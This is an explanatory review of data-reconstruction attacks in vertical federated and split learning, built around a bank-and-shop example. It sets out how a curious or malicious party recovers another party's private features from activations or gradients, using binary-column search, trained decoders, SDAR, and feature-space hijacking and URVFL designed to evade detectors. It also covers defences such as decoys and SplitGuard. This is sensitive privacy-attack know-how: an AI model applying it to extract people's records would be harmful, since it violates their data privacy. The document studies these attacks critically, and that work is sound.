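Suppose the bank collects activations for n customers while the weights stay fixed, and puts them in a table Z with one row per customer. Each column of Z is a weighted sum of the shop's feature columns. If these sums can be inverted, each feature column is also a weighted sum of the columns of Z. Most weighted sums of those columns produce many different values, so one that produces only zeros and ones is very probably a real feature.

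This works under four conditions:

- The cut comes straight after a linear first layer.
- There are at least as many outputs as features. In their experiments the first layer had 60 to 300 outputs.
- The weights have full rank, which means that no feature's weights are a combination of the other features' weights. They argue that randomly initialised networks usually keep this property during training.
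- No combination of features happens to look like a yes-or-no column.

Ye and colleagues support the last condition with intuition and experiments, but earlier work on a closely related problem gives it a firmer basis. *Matrix factorization with Binary Components* (Slawski, Hein and Lutsik, 2014) considers columns of random coin flips. The chance that a false binary column turns up shrinks roughly like (3/4)ⁿ, where n is the number of customers, so for ten features and 100 customers it is well below one in a billion. Real features aren't coin flips, but *Learning Binary Latent Variable Models* (Jaffe, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) gives a sufficient condition that doesn't involve chance. If all the features are yes-or-no, the answer is unique when, for each feature, some customer has only that feature and, for each pair of features, some customer has exactly those two.

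Take four customers and two activation columns, (4, 5, 5, 2) and (2, 5, 3, 2). The bank wants weights w₁ and w₂ for which the weighted sum of the columns contains only zeros and ones. The first two customers are enough to determine the weights, so it tries each possible pair of answers for them:

| Answers for the first two customers | w₁, w₂ | Result for all four customers |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5, −0.5 | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
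| (0, 1) | −0.2, 0.4 | (0, 1, 0.2, 0.4) |
| (1, 1) | 0.3, −0.1 | (1, 1, 1.2, 0.4) |

Only the first pattern extends to a column of zeros and ones. The shop could have produced these activations from a yes-or-no feature (1, 0, 1, 0), such as whether someone has ever returned goods, and a number of orders (1, 5, 2, 2). The first output would be the number of orders plus three times the yes-or-no feature, and the second would be the sum of the two features. The attack recovers the yes-or-no feature exactly but can't determine the number of orders.

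The bank gets this column without a name, so it would still have to work out what the answers were about, perhaps from how common each answer is or from a customer it knows. If the encoder has a bias, the bank can remove the bias by subtracting one customer's activations from everyone else's, but it may then be unable to tell yes from no.

### How long the search takes

With d features, the bank picks d customers whose rows are linearly independent and tries all 2ᵈ − 1 patterns other than all zeros. Checking one pattern against n customers takes about n·d multiplications, so the whole search takes about n·d·2ᵈ. For 10,000 customers, that is roughly 100 million multiplications with 10 features and 200 billion with 20. Each extra feature slightly more than doubles the work.

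Ye and colleagues proved that no method can find yes-or-no columns quickly in every case, unless the computer science conjecture that P and NP differ is false. They showed that such a method could also be used to quickly solve Exact Cover, a problem already known to be hard. An example of Exact Cover is working out whether a courier can choose from a list of possible delivery rounds so that every address gets exactly one visit.

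The proof turns this question into one about a table with one column for each round and one extra column. Finding a binary column means finding a weight for each of the table's columns.

1. One block of rows simply copies the weights into the result. The result can be binary only if every weight is 0 or 1, so each round is either in or out.
2. The next block has a row for each address. It counts the chosen rounds that visit the address and subtracts the extra column's weight.
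3. The last row is twice the total number of visits, minus twice the number of addresses multiplied by the extra weight. This is an even number, so it can be binary only if it is 0.

If the extra weight were 0, the last row would allow no visits, leaving the column of zeros, which doesn't count. The extra weight must therefore be 1, so the number of visits must equal the number of addresses. The second block then requires one or two visits to each address, and with that total each address gets exactly one. A binary column therefore exists exactly when the courier's problem has a solution.

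This result concerns only the worst case, and the difficulty grows with the number of features, not customers, so it doesn't protect anyone who holds only a few features. Ye and colleagues timed their search with up to 28 features on a rented cloud machine, and note that an attacker could let it run for weeks. Even having many features may not be enough protection. Slawski and colleagues, who had already used much the same search, found that checking a single further row eliminates many of the candidates. They report that integer programming, a standard optimisation technique, can handle 80 hidden columns, for which a full search would have to check about 10²⁴ patterns.

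The search takes longer if several passive parties use secure aggregation, so that the bank sees only the sum of their outputs. The attack still works in principle, but d becomes the total number of features across all of them. With ten shops holding ten features each, the bank would have 2¹⁰⁰ patterns to search.

### Perfect recovery on small tables

Ye and colleagues tested the attack on five public datasets in 2022. For the journal version, they dropped the mushroom dataset and added two medical ones.

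| Dataset | Records | Passive party's features | Yes-or-no features among them | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 41,188 | 8 | 1 (type of contact) | Both |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 10 | 1 (gender) | Both |
| Nursery applications | 12,960 | 6 | 1 (family finances) | Both |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 10 | 4 (one category, split up) | Both |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 15 | 5 | 2022 |
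| COVID symptoms | 5,434 | 12 | 12 | 2025 |
| Monkeypox (synthetic) | 25,000 | 8 | 8 | 2025 |

Without added noise, the attack recovered every yes-or-no feature with 100% accuracy. Always guessing the more common answer would get some customers wrong, so guessing can't explain this result. A second version of the attack uses regression instead of exact equations, so it can tolerate some noise in the activations.

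The fourth condition fails in the forest data, where a category is stored as four yes-or-no columns, one for each value. Developers often encode categories this way. Every record has a 1 in at most one of these columns, so adding any of them together gives another column of zeros and ones. The attack found all 15 possible sums of the four columns, which was enough to reconstruct the category.

The experiments show that the method works, but they used small tables. In the forest dataset, the passive party held only 10 of the 54 features. A real shop might hold hundreds, especially after splitting its categories into yes-or-no features. The bank would then have more of these features to find, but the search would take much longer.

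### Hiding the real answers among decoys

Ye and colleagues also proposed a defence called masquerade. The shop compresses its d features into d − 1 mixtures, so that the real yes-or-no columns are no longer exact weighted sums of what the bank receives. It then adds a decoy column containing a random 0 or 1 for each customer. The attack recovers the decoy, which matches the real feature about half the time, no better than chance.

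They acknowledged in 2022 that an attacker could adapt. Once the bank has found the decoy, it can run the attack again on only the customers whose decoy is 0, because the decoy contributes nothing to their activations. They tried this in the journal version. The attack recovered 93.8% of the answers in the bank marketing data with one decoy and 90.2% with two. In the credit data, it recovered 97.7% in both cases.

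Their remedy is to add more decoys until, on average, fewer than one customer shares any given combination. This takes about log₂ n decoys for n customers, or 16 for the bank marketing data. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points on five of the six datasets and rose slightly on the sixth. With 25 decoys, accuracy on the credit data fell from 82.5% to 78.1%. These losses may be more serious than they look, because a model can score well by predicting that everybody will repay their debts when most customers do.

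The extra decoys defeat this adaptation, but Ye and colleagues don't prove that they defeat every other one. The shop would also need to give each customer the same decoys every time. If it drew new ones for each request, the bank could ask about the same customer twice after training and subtract one reply from the other. The real features would cancel out, leaving only the effect of the decoys, and after enough repeats the bank could filter that effect out of everyone's activations.

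### Encoders with more than one layer

The attack on yes-or-no features fails if the shop applies a nonlinear function before sending its activations. One common choice replaces every negative number with zero. The columns the bank receives are then no longer weighted sums of the features, so the bank has no reason to expect that any weighted sum of those columns will recover a feature.

The rotation theorem, by contrast, carries over to deeper encoders as long as the first layer is fully connected. The rotation cancels out in that layer, so the later layers receive the same numbers as before. In the journal version, Ye and colleagues add that an encoder with two or more layers can approximate almost any function, so for any input there are weights that would produce a given output. This is a weaker safeguard than the theorem because it shows only that such weights exist. An attacker looks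 for the most likely explanation of the activations, and ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce most of those weights.

According to Ye and colleagues, one advantage of cutting at the first layer is that it gives the passive party the least opportunity to infer the labels. Taken to its limit, the label defence described earlier would therefore lead to the linear cut that exposes the shop's yes-or-no features.

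## How well can activations be inverted with example data or knowledge of the encoder?

In published tests, attackers who held a small number of complete records recovered most of the other party's features in the remaining records. Attackers who had only similar records from elsewhere also did well, while those who knew only the encoder's architecture mostly failed. These results are compatible with the rotation theorem, which applies only when the bank knows nothing about the features. All these attackers followed the training protocol.

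### Training a decoder on known records

Suppose the bank knows the shop's full record for m customers and has received their activations. It can train a second network, a decoder r, to turn activations back into features. It looks for the decoder weights that minimise

(1/m) Σ ‖r(zᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the known record of customer i, zᵢ is that customer's activations, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared errors over all the features. The bank then runs the decoder on everyone else's activations. It doesn't need the encoder's weights or even its architecture.

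If the activations don't determine the features, the decoder outputs an average of the features that could have produced them. In the earlier example, the shop's encoder computed half of spending minus the share of goods returned, so customers with features (0.8, 0.3), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.1) all have an activation of 0.1. If the bank's known customers with that activation were split equally among the three, the best decoder would output (0.6, 0.2) every time. This is more informative than the average over all customers, but exactly right for only one of the three. A second activation with different weights would let the decoder distinguish them.

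The bank could get its known records by asking the shop to run the encoder on made-up customers, by planting customers of its own, or through a leak. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Partitioned Attributes* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) studied planted and intercepted records. In its example, the attacker registers with an online shop and makes artificial purchases. The paper calls this attacker honest-but-curious, although planting customers involves more than passive observation.

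Two parties each held half of the features in each dataset, and the attacker had the top model. One dataset, Purchase100, has 197,324 records with 600 yes-or-no features, so the victim held 300. Using known records for fewer than 2,000 people (under 1%), the attacker found over 90% of the victim's "yes" answers, compared with the half that random guessing would find. A three-party test rules out the possibility that the attacker simply answered yes to everything, which would also find every "yes". With 1% of records known, the attacker got only 6.5% of one victim's answers wrong and 5.1% of the other's.

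Zhang and colleagues didn't test how well the attacker could have predicted the missing answers from its own columns alone. Purchases tend to be correlated, so the attacker may have been able to achieve some of this accuracy without the activations.

The encoder changes during training, so a decoder goes out of date. Zhang and colleagues tried both training a new decoder on the known records from a single round and training one decoder continuously as known records came up. The continuously trained decoder usually did better because it had more examples. Both did slightly better on Purchase100 when the parties trained on larger batches, since more of the known records then passed through the same version of the encoder.

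### How much the attacker needs to know

In *UIFV*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared four attackers with different resources. They used three tables (bank marketing, census income and credit card default) and gave each party half of the categorical and half of the numerical features. They also used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images, and split each image down the middle. Each encoder for the tables had three fully connected layers and sent 100 activations. The attackers tried to recover records that the parties hadn't used for training, so the results apply to people whose records are used only for prediction.

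| What the attacker has | Bank | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar records, and queries to the encoder | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Similar records only | 95.7% | 80.8% | 96.0% |
| Queries only | 66.2% | 94.8% | 44.3% |
| A few of the victim's real records | 90.1% | 72.8% | 93.8% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 21.0% | 11.1% | 13.9% |

The scores are the share of feature values the attacker got right. An attacker that can send queries but has no similar records has to invent customer records. Yang and colleagues had it do this from the column headings, picking categories at random and drawing numbers from a plausible range. When it sent random numbers instead, its score on the bank data fell from 66% to 27%.

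The leaked records are the most worrying case for the shop because the attacker needs so few. On the half-photographs, 8 leaked examples gave a PSNR of 19.3 decibels, and 64 gave 22.3 decibels, which corresponds to an MSE of about 0.006 for pixel values from 0 to 1.

The scores on tables should be discounted somewhat because a numerical value counts as right if it is within 0.2 of the truth on a scale from −1 to 1. If ages ran from 20 to 100, a guess within eight years would count. If a feature followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 on this scale, guessing the mean every time would score about 95%. The categorical scores are harder to explain by guessing. In the bank data, the attacker with only similar records got 99.0% of the categorical answers right, which guessing could match only if nearly all customers gave the same answers.

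The other problem is that the attacker's similar records may have included some of the records it was trying to recover, which would make its scores too high. Yang and colleagues used 80% of each table for training and the remaining 20% as targets, which leaves no separate group for the similar records. The attacker with leaked records doesn't depend on similar records, so its results are probably the safer guide.

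### Building a substitute encoder

An attacker with similar records but no queries has features without matching activations, so it can't train a decoder directly. It first has to build a substitute for the shop's encoder. In the vertical case, the bank looks for a substitute f̃ that minimises

(1/m) Σ L(g(f̃(xᵢ), f′(x′ᵢ)), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the shop-type and bank-type features of an example customer, yᵢ is that customer's label, and L is the prediction loss. The bank keeps its own encoder f′ and the top model g fixed. The top model was trained on the shop's real activations, so a substitute encoder that achieves a low loss with it should produce similar activations. The bank can then run its example records through the substitute and train a decoder on the resulting activations.

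Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags built an early attack of this kind in 2022, using example records and the model's confidence scores. According to Yang and colleagues, it has no decoder and instead runs a new search for each customer, looking for features x that minimise ‖f̃(x) − z‖². In Yang and colleagues' tests, it got 55.9%, 18.9% and 41.1% of values right on the three tables, well below their own attack. But they also say it suits only logistic regression and networks without a nonlinear function in the output layer, so their tests may have been unfavourable to it.

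PCAT (Gao and Zhang, 2023) trains a decoder on the outputs of a substitute for the client's encoder. Zhu and colleagues found that this basic approach often fails because many different encoders can work with the same top model. The substitute overfits the attacker's examples, and its activations stop resembling the client's. The decoder then reconstructs the client's pictures badly, even though it works well on the attacker's own.

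Their attack, SDAR, adds two discriminators, networks that try to tell real data from imitations. The first, q₁, estimates the probability that a set of activations came from the client's real encoder. The second, q₂, estimates the probability that a picture is genuine. In two-party split learning, where the server has the labels, each round goes like this:

1. The client sends activations z and the server completes a normal training step.
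2. The server takes an example picture x̃ with label ỹ and computes the substitute's activations, z̃ = f̃(x̃).
3. It adjusts the substitute to reduce L(g(z̃), ỹ) − λ₁ log q₁(z̃). The first term rewards correct predictions, and the second rewards activations that q₁ takes for the client's.
4. It trains q₁ to get better at telling z from z̃.
5. It adjusts the decoder to reduce ‖r(z̃) − x̃‖² − λ₂ log q₂(r(z)). The decoder has to reproduce the example pictures and also turn the client's activations into something that looks like a photograph.
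6. It trains q₂ to tell the reconstructions r(z) from the example pictures.
7. It keeps r(z) as its current estimate of the client's pictures.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much weight the discriminators get. The extra work is small. When the client had 15 of the network's 20 layers, a round took 0.17 seconds with SDAR and 0.13 seconds with PCAT.

### Cut depth, width and the amount of example data

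Zhu and colleagues tested SDAR mainly on CIFAR-10, with one client holding whole images. The client and the attacker started with the same number of images, with no overlap. The network was ResNet-20, which has 19 convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The table gives the MSE for pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Layers the client runs | SDAR | PCAT | SDAR, architecture unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
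| 9 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| 11 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| 13 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| 15 | 0.021 | 0.057 | 0.026 |

They don't report a baseline of guessing the average, but it is easy to estimate. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so answering with the average colour every time would give an MSE of about 0.06. At the deepest cut in the table, PCAT was barely better than that, while SDAR's error was about a third of it and the pictures were still recognisable. (Zhu and colleagues ran PCAT themselves, as the developers of a competing attack. Its inventors had tested it on a much wider network with at most four convolutional layers on the client's side.)

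The discriminator for activations accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, SDAR's error at the deepest cut rose from 0.021 to 0.058, which is no better than PCAT's. Removing the discriminator for pictures raised the error only to 0.023.

A deeper cut therefore helps, but the attack did not suddenly stop working at any depth tested. When Zhu and colleagues gave the client all 19 convolutional layers, leaving the server with just 650 weights, the attack's error was still falling as training went on. They also found that a narrower encoder leaks less because it sends fewer numbers. Even at 15 layers, ResNet-20 sends 4,096 activations for a picture with 3,072 pixel values, so the activations have plenty of room for the original information.

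The attacker didn't need much data. When it had roughly 1,500 pictures, 5% as many as the client, the error at 15 layers rose from 0.021 to 0.030. A mismatch between the attacker's pictures and the client's had a similar effect. On CIFAR-100, removing ten of the 100 kinds of object from the attacker's examples raised the error from 0.022 to 0.033. All of these examples had labels, and SDAR can't use examples from categories outside the client's task.

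### Knowing only the architecture

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek designed UnSplit in 2022 for a server with no example data. It knows how many layers the encoder has and how they are connected, but not the weights. The server starts with random weights W̃ and a blank image X̃, and alternates between two problems:

- Keep the weights fixed and find the image that minimises MSE(f̃(X̃, W̃), z) + λ TV(X̃).
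- Keep the image fixed and find the weights that minimise MSE(f̃(X̃, W̃), z).

Total variation (TV) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Penalising it favours smooth pictures, so this attacker does use some knowledge of the data, namely that it consists of images.

UnSplit can match the activations without recovering the original image. Zhu and colleagues couldn't recognise anything in its reconstructions when the client ran 9 to 15 layers. UnSplit also took nearly two hours to process one batch at the deepest cut.

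Semenov and colleagues tested UnSplit against single-layer encoders to see whether dense (fully connected) layers protect better than convolutional ones. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10, for which the dense version was MLP-Mixer, an image network built from dense layers. In every test, one client held whole images.

| Dataset | Encoder | Image MSE | Activation MSE | FID | Model accuracy |
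|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dense | 0.27 | 0.00000003 | 394 | 98.4% |
| | Convolutional | 0.05 | 0.02 | 261 | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Dense | 0.19 | 0.00004 | 361 | 88.3% |
| | Convolutional | 0.37 | 0.04 | 169 | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dense | 1.398 | 0.000006 | 423 | 89.3% |
| | Convolutional | 0.056 | 0.004 | 455 | 93.6% |

The activation column is the most informative. Against dense encoders, the attack reproduced the activations almost perfectly and still came up with the wrong picture. This is what the rotation theorem would lead you to expect. Increasing the smoothness penalty to λ = 100 didn't help. (They calculated image errors on normalised pictures, so values above 1 are possible, and the figures aren't comparable with those for SDAR.)

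The image scores are less consistent. Semenov and colleagues prefer the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses an image recognition network to compare two sets of pictures. A lower FID means the sets are more alike, so more information has leaked. By MSE, the dense encoder protected CIFAR-10 far better than the convolutional one, but by FID it did slightly worse (423 against 455). On Fashion-MNIST, the dense encoder did better by FID but worse by MSE, which Semenov and colleagues attribute to differences in background pixels.

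FID seems a poor measure of privacy because it compares whole sets of images. If an attacker reconstructed every image perfectly but assigned each one to the wrong person, the FID would still be zero.

These experiments also provide little evidence about deeper encoders. Semenov and colleagues compared single-layer encoders because they couldn't fully reproduce UnSplit's published results with its own code, and the reconstructions were badly degraded at deeper cuts even without a defence. The dense encoder lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by less than one point on the simpler datasets.

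They conclude more broadly that even the most powerful attacks of this type fail against dense encoders, but they tested only UnSplit and a hijacking attack, in which the server manipulates training. The UIFV tests also used dense encoders for tables, and a decoder trained on a few leaked records still got 73% to 94% of values right. Dense layers may therefore stop an attacker who knows only the architecture, but a company shouldn't rely on them against an attacker who has example records.

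### Could the shop attack the bank?

Kang and colleagues thought it impractical for the shop to attack the bank's features. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (not the team behind SDAR) dispute this in *Vulnerabilities of Data Protection in Vertical Federated Learning Training and Countermeasures*. Their attack, VFLRecon, relies on the gradient a party receives for a customer, which also depends on the other party's data because both parties' activations go into the same top model. The attack doesn't use anyone else's activations.

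The attacker needs about 1,000 complete records, with all features and labels. It uses them to simulate the whole system, including the other party. At each simulated step, it records how its encoder changed and which gradient it received. It then trains a network to predict the other party's features from this data and its own features, and applies the network to the real training run.

One study divided the features of six datasets, three tabular and three image, between parties. Without encryption, the mean squared error in reconstructing the missing features was between 0.01 and 0.07. A model that predicted those features from the attacker's own features had errors between 0.12 and 0.25.

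This imputation baseline may have been weak. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 0.23, and if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, guessing the average would have given a much lower error. The attack's results are also surprisingly good. It reconstructed the missing halves of face photographs with an error of 0.01, using gradients that reflect those halves only indirectly, through the other party's encoder and the top model. The simulated encoders also start from different random weights than the real ones, so the same gradient may correspond to different inputs in each. The result would matter a great deal for the bank if it held up, but it needs independent replication.

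### Would a real attacker have the examples?

Zhu and colleagues argue that both sides must agree on a task before training, so the server knows what kind of data to look for and can collect public or synthetic examples. This is convincing for images, since a hospital's partner can probably find other chest X-rays. But the bank would need shopping records with the same columns and coding as the shop's, for people whose income, debts and repayment history it also knows. Public datasets are unlikely to contain such records.

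Zhu, Chen and colleagues suggest buying a small amount of data from a broker or another participant, or generating synthetic records and using the trained model to label them. Yang and colleagues suggest colluding with some of the victim's employees. The bank's own staff may be an easier source. If a few dozen of them are customers of the shop and hand over their order histories, the bank would have real records with matching activations without involving anyone at the shop. Those records might still lack features that customers never see, such as the shop's estimate of how likely someone is to return goods.

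Planting fake customers takes more effort, because the attacker would have needed nearly 2,000 of them, each with a plausible shopping history, to make up 1% of the records in Purchase100. The shop may also notice that many new customers with odd habits use the same bank.

### From images to tables

SDAR and UnSplit both exploit the regularity of photographs, which the shop's table largely lacks. SDAR's second discriminator is trained to recognise real pictures, and UnSplit penalises reconstructions that aren't smooth. None of these studies tested SDAR on tables, and the experiments on tables kept the encoder's depth fixed, so they don't show how much a deeper one would help.

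Tables can be easier to attack in other ways. They usually have far fewer features than a photograph has pixels, and many of these features have only a few possible values, so an approximate reconstruction is often enough to identify the exact value. In the UIFV tests, the victim held about 7 to 12 of the original features and sent 100 activations per customer. An encoder that outputs more numbers than it receives is unlikely to discard much information, which makes the features easier for a decoder to reconstruct. A shop that holds 300 features and sends 10 activations would be much better protected, although those 10 could still reveal the features that matter most for the prediction.

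Text has discrete values too, since a language model's input is a sequence of words or word fragments from a fixed list. Semenov and colleagues caution that their argument for dense layers relies on continuous inputs and may not apply to language models. They also expect UnSplit to be impractical for language models, because fitting a substitute for such a large network would take too much computing power.

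## What can the active party learn by manipulating training?

A malicious bank can train the shop's encoder to produce activations that the bank already knows how to decode. In experiments on images, this attack exposed much more than analysing an honest exchange did. The gains on tabular data were smaller, and every successful attack relied on example records.

### Why the bank controls the shop's encoder

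The shop sees only the gradients the bank returns, not the loss. An honest bank computes these gradients from the error in its default predictions, but a malicious bank can compute them from any other objective, and the shop will unknowingly train its encoder towards that objective.

In the earlier example, the encoder has weights of 0.5 for spending and −1 for returns, and the customer's features are 0.8 and 0.3. Suppose this customer works for the bank, so the bank knows the spending figure and wants the activation to equal it. The activation is 0.1, so the bank sends back a gradient of 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. With a step size of 0.1, the shop's weights become 0.556 and −0.979, and the activation rises to about 0.15. If the bank keeps doing this with a few known customers whose shopping habits differ, the weights approach 1 and 0, and the activations the shop sends come to match every customer's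 spending.

Checking that the joint model predicts well wouldn't reveal this. As Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek point out in *SplitGuard* (2021), a malicious server can train a legitimate model on the side, using the same activations, and present that model whenever someone asks for an accuracy test. (In horizontal learning, each client has the whole model and can test it alone.)

### Feature-space hijacking

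*Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) showed that a split learning server can learn private features by manipulating training, without prior information about anyone in the training data. It needs only unlabelled examples of the same kind of data, such as other photographs of faces.

The server uses these examples to train its own encoder f̃ and a decoder that reverses it. It also trains a discriminator q, which estimates the probability that a set of activations came from f̃ and not from the client's encoder f. It then replaces the prediction loss with

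log(1 − q(f(x)))

The hijacking loss falls as the discriminator assigns a higher probability to the client's activations having come from the server's encoder. Following the gradients of this loss trains the client to produce activations that resemble the server's, so the server's decoder starts to recover the private inputs from them. Hijacking therefore makes the client's encoder imitate the server's substitute, whereas the passive attack SDAR makes a substitute encoder imitate the client's.

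Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, clothes, characters from many alphabets and celebrity faces, always with convolutional encoders. The reconstructions were accurate after about 1,000 training steps for digits and clothes, and about 3,000 for faces. Across the four cut depths they tried, deeper cuts slowed the attack but barely changed the final error, so adding layers may protect less against a malicious server than against a curious one.

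The server's examples didn't have to match the private data closely. A server with a more varied collection of faces reconstructed the celebrities almost as well as one with other celebrity photographs. When the researchers removed one digit from the server's examples, it reconstructed that digit with only slightly more error, except for zero, where the error increased more. In a variant that looked for a single attribute, the server identified the gender of the people photographed with over 90% accuracy.

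### Attackers with features of their own

In *Active Gradient Manipulation for Privacy Breaching in Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), Jeter, Vu and colleagues studied two attacks they had first proposed in 2023. In both, the attacker is the active party and already holds part of each record. It trains a network to rebuild complete records from all the parties' activations, and returns gradients that help this network instead of the prediction model.

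The first attack, AIN, requires complete records for some of the people in the training data, as in the spending example. The second, AGN, uses only records drawn from the same population. The attacker inserts the true values of its own columns into each rebuilt record, and a discriminator then checks whether the record looks real. A private half that doesn't fit those columns should make the record look fake.

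On US census data with 68 questions, AGN recovered about 99% of the private half of the answers. AIN needed around 3,000 known records to do as well. When the attacker held the answers to only 14 questions, AGN still recovered 95.9% of the rest. When four passive parties held the private features instead of one, AGN's accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 98.1%, while AIN's fell from 95.7% to 86.5%.

These percentages overstate the leak. Jeter and colleagues turned the 68 questions into 396 yes-or-no columns, and the squared errors they report for AGN suggest that accuracy counts each column separately. Each person answers "yes" in only 68 of the columns, so guessing "no" every time would be right about 83% of the time. Guessing the most common answer to each question would do at least as well. AGN still scores well above 83%, but Jeter and colleagues don't compare it with predicting the private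 answers from the attacker's own columns, which could also work well because census answers are often closely related.

### Looking for hijacking in the gradients

Feature-space hijacking ignores the labels, which gives the client a way to detect it. In SplitGuard, the client occasionally sends a batch with randomised labels and compares the resulting gradients with those from normal batches. Wrong labels should produce larger gradients that point in a different direction if the server is training the agreed model, but should make no difference if it is hijacking the encoder.

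Let F be the set of gradients from fake batches and R the set from normal ones, which the client also splits at random into R₁ and R₂. Write a for the angle between the summed gradients of two sets, and d for the difference in their average length. The basic score is

S = [a(F, R) × d(F, R) − a(R₁, R₂) × d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂)]

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second product measures how much normal gradients differ from each other by chance. The client rescales S to run from 0 to 1, and a low score suggests an attack. In tests on four image datasets, Erdoğan and colleagues found that the difference showed up before the server could extract useful information. The client discards its own updates from the fake batches, but an honest server can't, so the method slightly harms the model.

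In *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose*, Fu, Ma and colleagues (2023) showed how a malicious server can evade a check that uses records with false labels. Alongside its attack, the server trains a legitimate model, which makes unusually large errors on those records. The server can therefore spot them and return gradients that look like those from an honest server.

Fu and colleagues' own detector, Gradients Scrutinizer, compares the gradients of pairs of records without changing any labels. In honest training, two records with the same label tend to get more similar gradients than two with different labels, whereas in hijacked training the expected similarity is the same for both kinds of pair. They report that it detected the original attack, their own evasive version of that attack and four further attempts to evade the detector.

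Both detectors require the client to know the labels, as it does in ordinary split learning. The shop doesn't know them because the bank holds the default records, so it can't send false default records or sort its gradients by label. The shop therefore couldn't run either detector, and neither would catch plain feature-space hijacking.

### An attack designed to pass the tests

Yao and colleagues were the first in this line of work to consider detection when separate parties hold the features. SplitGuard still detected the hijacking attack when the honest prediction loss was added to the hijacking loss. Their attack, URVFL, instead uses a discriminator that distinguishes activations by both source and label. For a customer who defaulted, the gradients push the shop's encoder towards the activations that the bank's own encoder produces for defaulters. The gradients therefore depend on the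 labels, as they do in honest training.

This attack requires example records with labels and every party's features. In the main tests, the attacker had one example record for every ten training records, with no overlap between the two sets. It also had half of the features and tried to recover the other half. The table gives the mean squared error on two tabular datasets (credit card default and network traffic from connected devices) and three image datasets.

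| Attack | Credit | Network traffic | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAR (passive) | 0.533 | 1.608 | 0.084 | 0.307 | 0.136 |
| AGN | 0.966 | 2.231 | 0.480 | 0.441 | 0.379 |
| Feature-space hijacking | 0.503 | 1.577 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.103 |
| The same, stopped by SplitGuard | 0.788 | 1.690 | 0.516 | 0.177 | 0.311 |
| URVFL | 0.419 | 1.382 | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.070 |

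URVFL had the lowest error on every dataset, but it didn't necessarily do better than guessing on all of them. Yao and colleagues standardised the features of both tables to a variance of 1, so guessing each feature's mean should give an error of about 1. URVFL's error was clearly lower than this on the credit data, but every attack had a higher error on the network data. A few extreme values could have raised the error from guessing too, but Yao and colleagues don't report that baseline. AGN, which was very successful on the census data, barely improved on guessing for the credit data.

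Some of the success on the credit data probably comes from the attacker's own columns. A separate test used URVFL to try to recover 30% of the features. The error was 0.83 when the attacker had no features and 0.52 when it had the other 70%. A bank with complete example records could use the correlations between its own columns and the missing ones without manipulating the gradients, so the attack should be compared with imputation.

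The image results are stronger. On CIFAR-10, always guessing the average colour would give an error of about 0.25, while URVFL's error was 0.030. These errors are for pixel values from −1 to 1, which makes them four times as large as on a 0-to-1 scale. The comparison with SDAR may be unfair, though. SDAR's error of 0.307 is equivalent to 0.077 on the 0-to-1 scale, but its original experiments gave 0.030 or less. Those experiments used whole images and a different network, but SDAR should still not normally do worse than guessing the average colour.

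URVFL also depends on suitable examples and a good guess at the design of the victim's encoder. With Tiny ImageNet pictures as examples, its error on CIFAR-10 rose to between 0.17 and 0.19. When the attacker's encoder used dense layers and the victim's was convolutional, the error rose to 0.25, no better than guessing the average colour.

Neither detector caught URVFL. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, individual SplitGuard scores fell below the alarm threshold in the first few rounds, but the average stayed above it. Yao and colleagues also averaged the Gradients Scrutinizer scores, which were unstable and often led to false judgements. That detector didn't work at all on the credit data, where 77% of customers had the same label. *SplitOut*, a later detector that looks for outliers, addresses the complaint that earlier methods rely on rules of thumb and have many settings to tune.

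The word "undetectable" in the attack's full title is too strong, because Yao and colleagues found that URVFL changes the distribution of gradient lengths. On tabular data, the attack's gradients were longer on average and more varied in length than honest ones, while on images the reverse was true. They suggest that a passive party could first train a model on public data to learn what honest gradients look like. To do this, the shop would need public records that include the same kinds of features and labels as the bank's, but it may not know what the bank is predicting.

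### Do dense encoders stop these attacks?

Semenov and colleagues repeated feature-space hijacking on images of digits and clothes. The server recovered the images when the encoder was convolutional, but failed completely when the encoder had one or more dense layers, even when the researchers varied the design of the server's own networks. A very small dense model also resisted the attack.

They suspect that the rotation argument explains this, but their results also point to a kind of collapse that is common in adversarial training. The server's decoder worked equally well on its own examples in both cases, but the alignment failed. The client's encoder mapped all kinds of picture to a few groups of activations, so the decoder produced only a few kinds of picture. A different training method might avoid this.

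Later attacks succeeded against dense encoders. Jeter and colleagues used them for digits and census records, and for AGN on CIFAR-10, and still recovered recognisable images. Yao and colleagues used two dense layers for both tables, and even plain hijacking had an error of 0.503 on the credit data, about half that of guessing the mean. Unlike Semenov's server, these attackers held half of each record and, in AIN's case, knew some training records in full. The bank would have the first advantage and could easily acquire the second. Jeter and colleagues conclude that dense or deeper encoders offer limited protection when the attacker takes part in training them.

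### Why this doesn't contradict the impossibility proof

The proof covers even a malicious bank, but only one that knows nothing about the features. Example records give the bank that knowledge, because a discriminator trained on them would reject a rotated version of the data with negative spending. If the bank had rotated examples instead, the same attack would push its reconstructions toward the rotated data.

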